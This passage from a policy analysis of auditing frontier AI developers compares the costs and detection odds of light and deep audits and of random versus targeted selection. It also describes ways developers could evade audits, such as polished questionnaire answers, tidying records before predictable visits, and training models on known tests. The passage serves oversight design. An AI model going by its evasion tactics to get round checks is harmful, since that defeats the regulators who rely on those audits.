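| Chance of catching a given developer's error | 24% | 18% |

The deeper AAL-2 audits catch more fraud, but the lighter AAL-1 audits catch more errors. The AAL-1 audits reach twice as many developers, so the AAL-2 audits catch more cases of a problem only where each audit is more than twice as likely to detect it. Buying more AAL-1 audits does little to expose a company that has hidden a skipped test, because each audit will probably miss it.

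Neither the lighter nor the deeper audits alone would deter the hypothetical developer, which skips its tests unless the probability of detection exceeds 20%. Adding an independent 10% chance that an employee reports the breach raises that probability to about 15% with the lighter audits and 24% with the deeper ones, so only the deeper audits would then deter it.

Different assumptions could reverse either result. AAL-1 audits would be better against fraud too if they caught more than 25% of frauds. They would also be better if an AAL-2 audit cost $3 million, because the regulator could then afford only one and would have a 5% chance of catching a given fraud. If AAL-2 audits caught more than 80% of errors, they would be better against both problems.

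A larger budget also favours depth. Once the regulator has spent $5 million on a light audit of all ten developers, more light audits add little. With $7 million it could instead do seven AAL-2 audits and catch 42% of errors, compared with 40% from lightly auditing all ten. Frontier developers could easily pay for this between them, so the choice between breadth and depth is difficult mainly if the regulator has to use a small public budget.

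Whether the deeper audit is worth the extra $500,000 depends on how much harm a false claim could cause. If 5% of developers commit fraud, 100 AAL-2 audits would catch two more frauds than 100 AAL-1 audits, at an extra cost of $50 million, or $25 million per additional fraud caught. That is worth paying to prevent even a 3% chance of a disaster causing $1 billion in damage, but not to catch a false claim about a staff training course.

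### Random and targeted follow-up

The regulator could send all ten developers a detailed questionnaire and use the answers to help decide which to audit, rather than choosing entirely at random. A test that finished after the release date, a blank where competitors gave a number, or a threshold that changed between two years' answers would each justify a closer look. The answers would also tell auditors which records to request, so they could spend less of an expensive audit getting to know the company.

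If a regulator audits every developer that admits a problem, developers will soon admit fewer problems. The regulator would do better to audit developers whose answers are evasive or contradict other evidence, and to treat candid admissions more leniently, as far as it can without undermining deterrence.

Companies will also learn which answers attract auditors. Suppose the regulator gives all three AAL-2 audits to the developers with the weakest answers. A fraudulent developer with a good lawyer can then avoid an audit by writing polished answers. If the regulator instead audits the two developers with the weakest answers and draws the third at random from the other eight, that fraudulent developer has a one in eight chance of being audited and about a 6% chance of being caught. That is less than the 15% from three random draws, but a fraudulent developer with one of the two weakest sets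 of answers now has a 50% chance of being caught. Two more random audits, for another $2 million, would raise the chance of catching the developer with polished answers to about 19%.

Predictable timing creates similar opportunities. A developer that knows auditors come every January can tidy its records in December, much as nursing homes had more staff around the time of their inspections. If last year's audit exempts a company this year, the company can skip a test knowing that it won't be audited until the exemption ends. The regulator should therefore keep recently audited developers in the draw, and make the draw only after all developers have submitted their answers.

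A developer can also cut corners on its other models if auditors always examine the flagship. Brundage and colleagues propose random samples of logs, comparisons between public and private documents and, at the highest level, unannounced inspections. They also want auditors to test models where the company can't watch, so that it doesn't learn the tests and train its next model to pass them. They say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.
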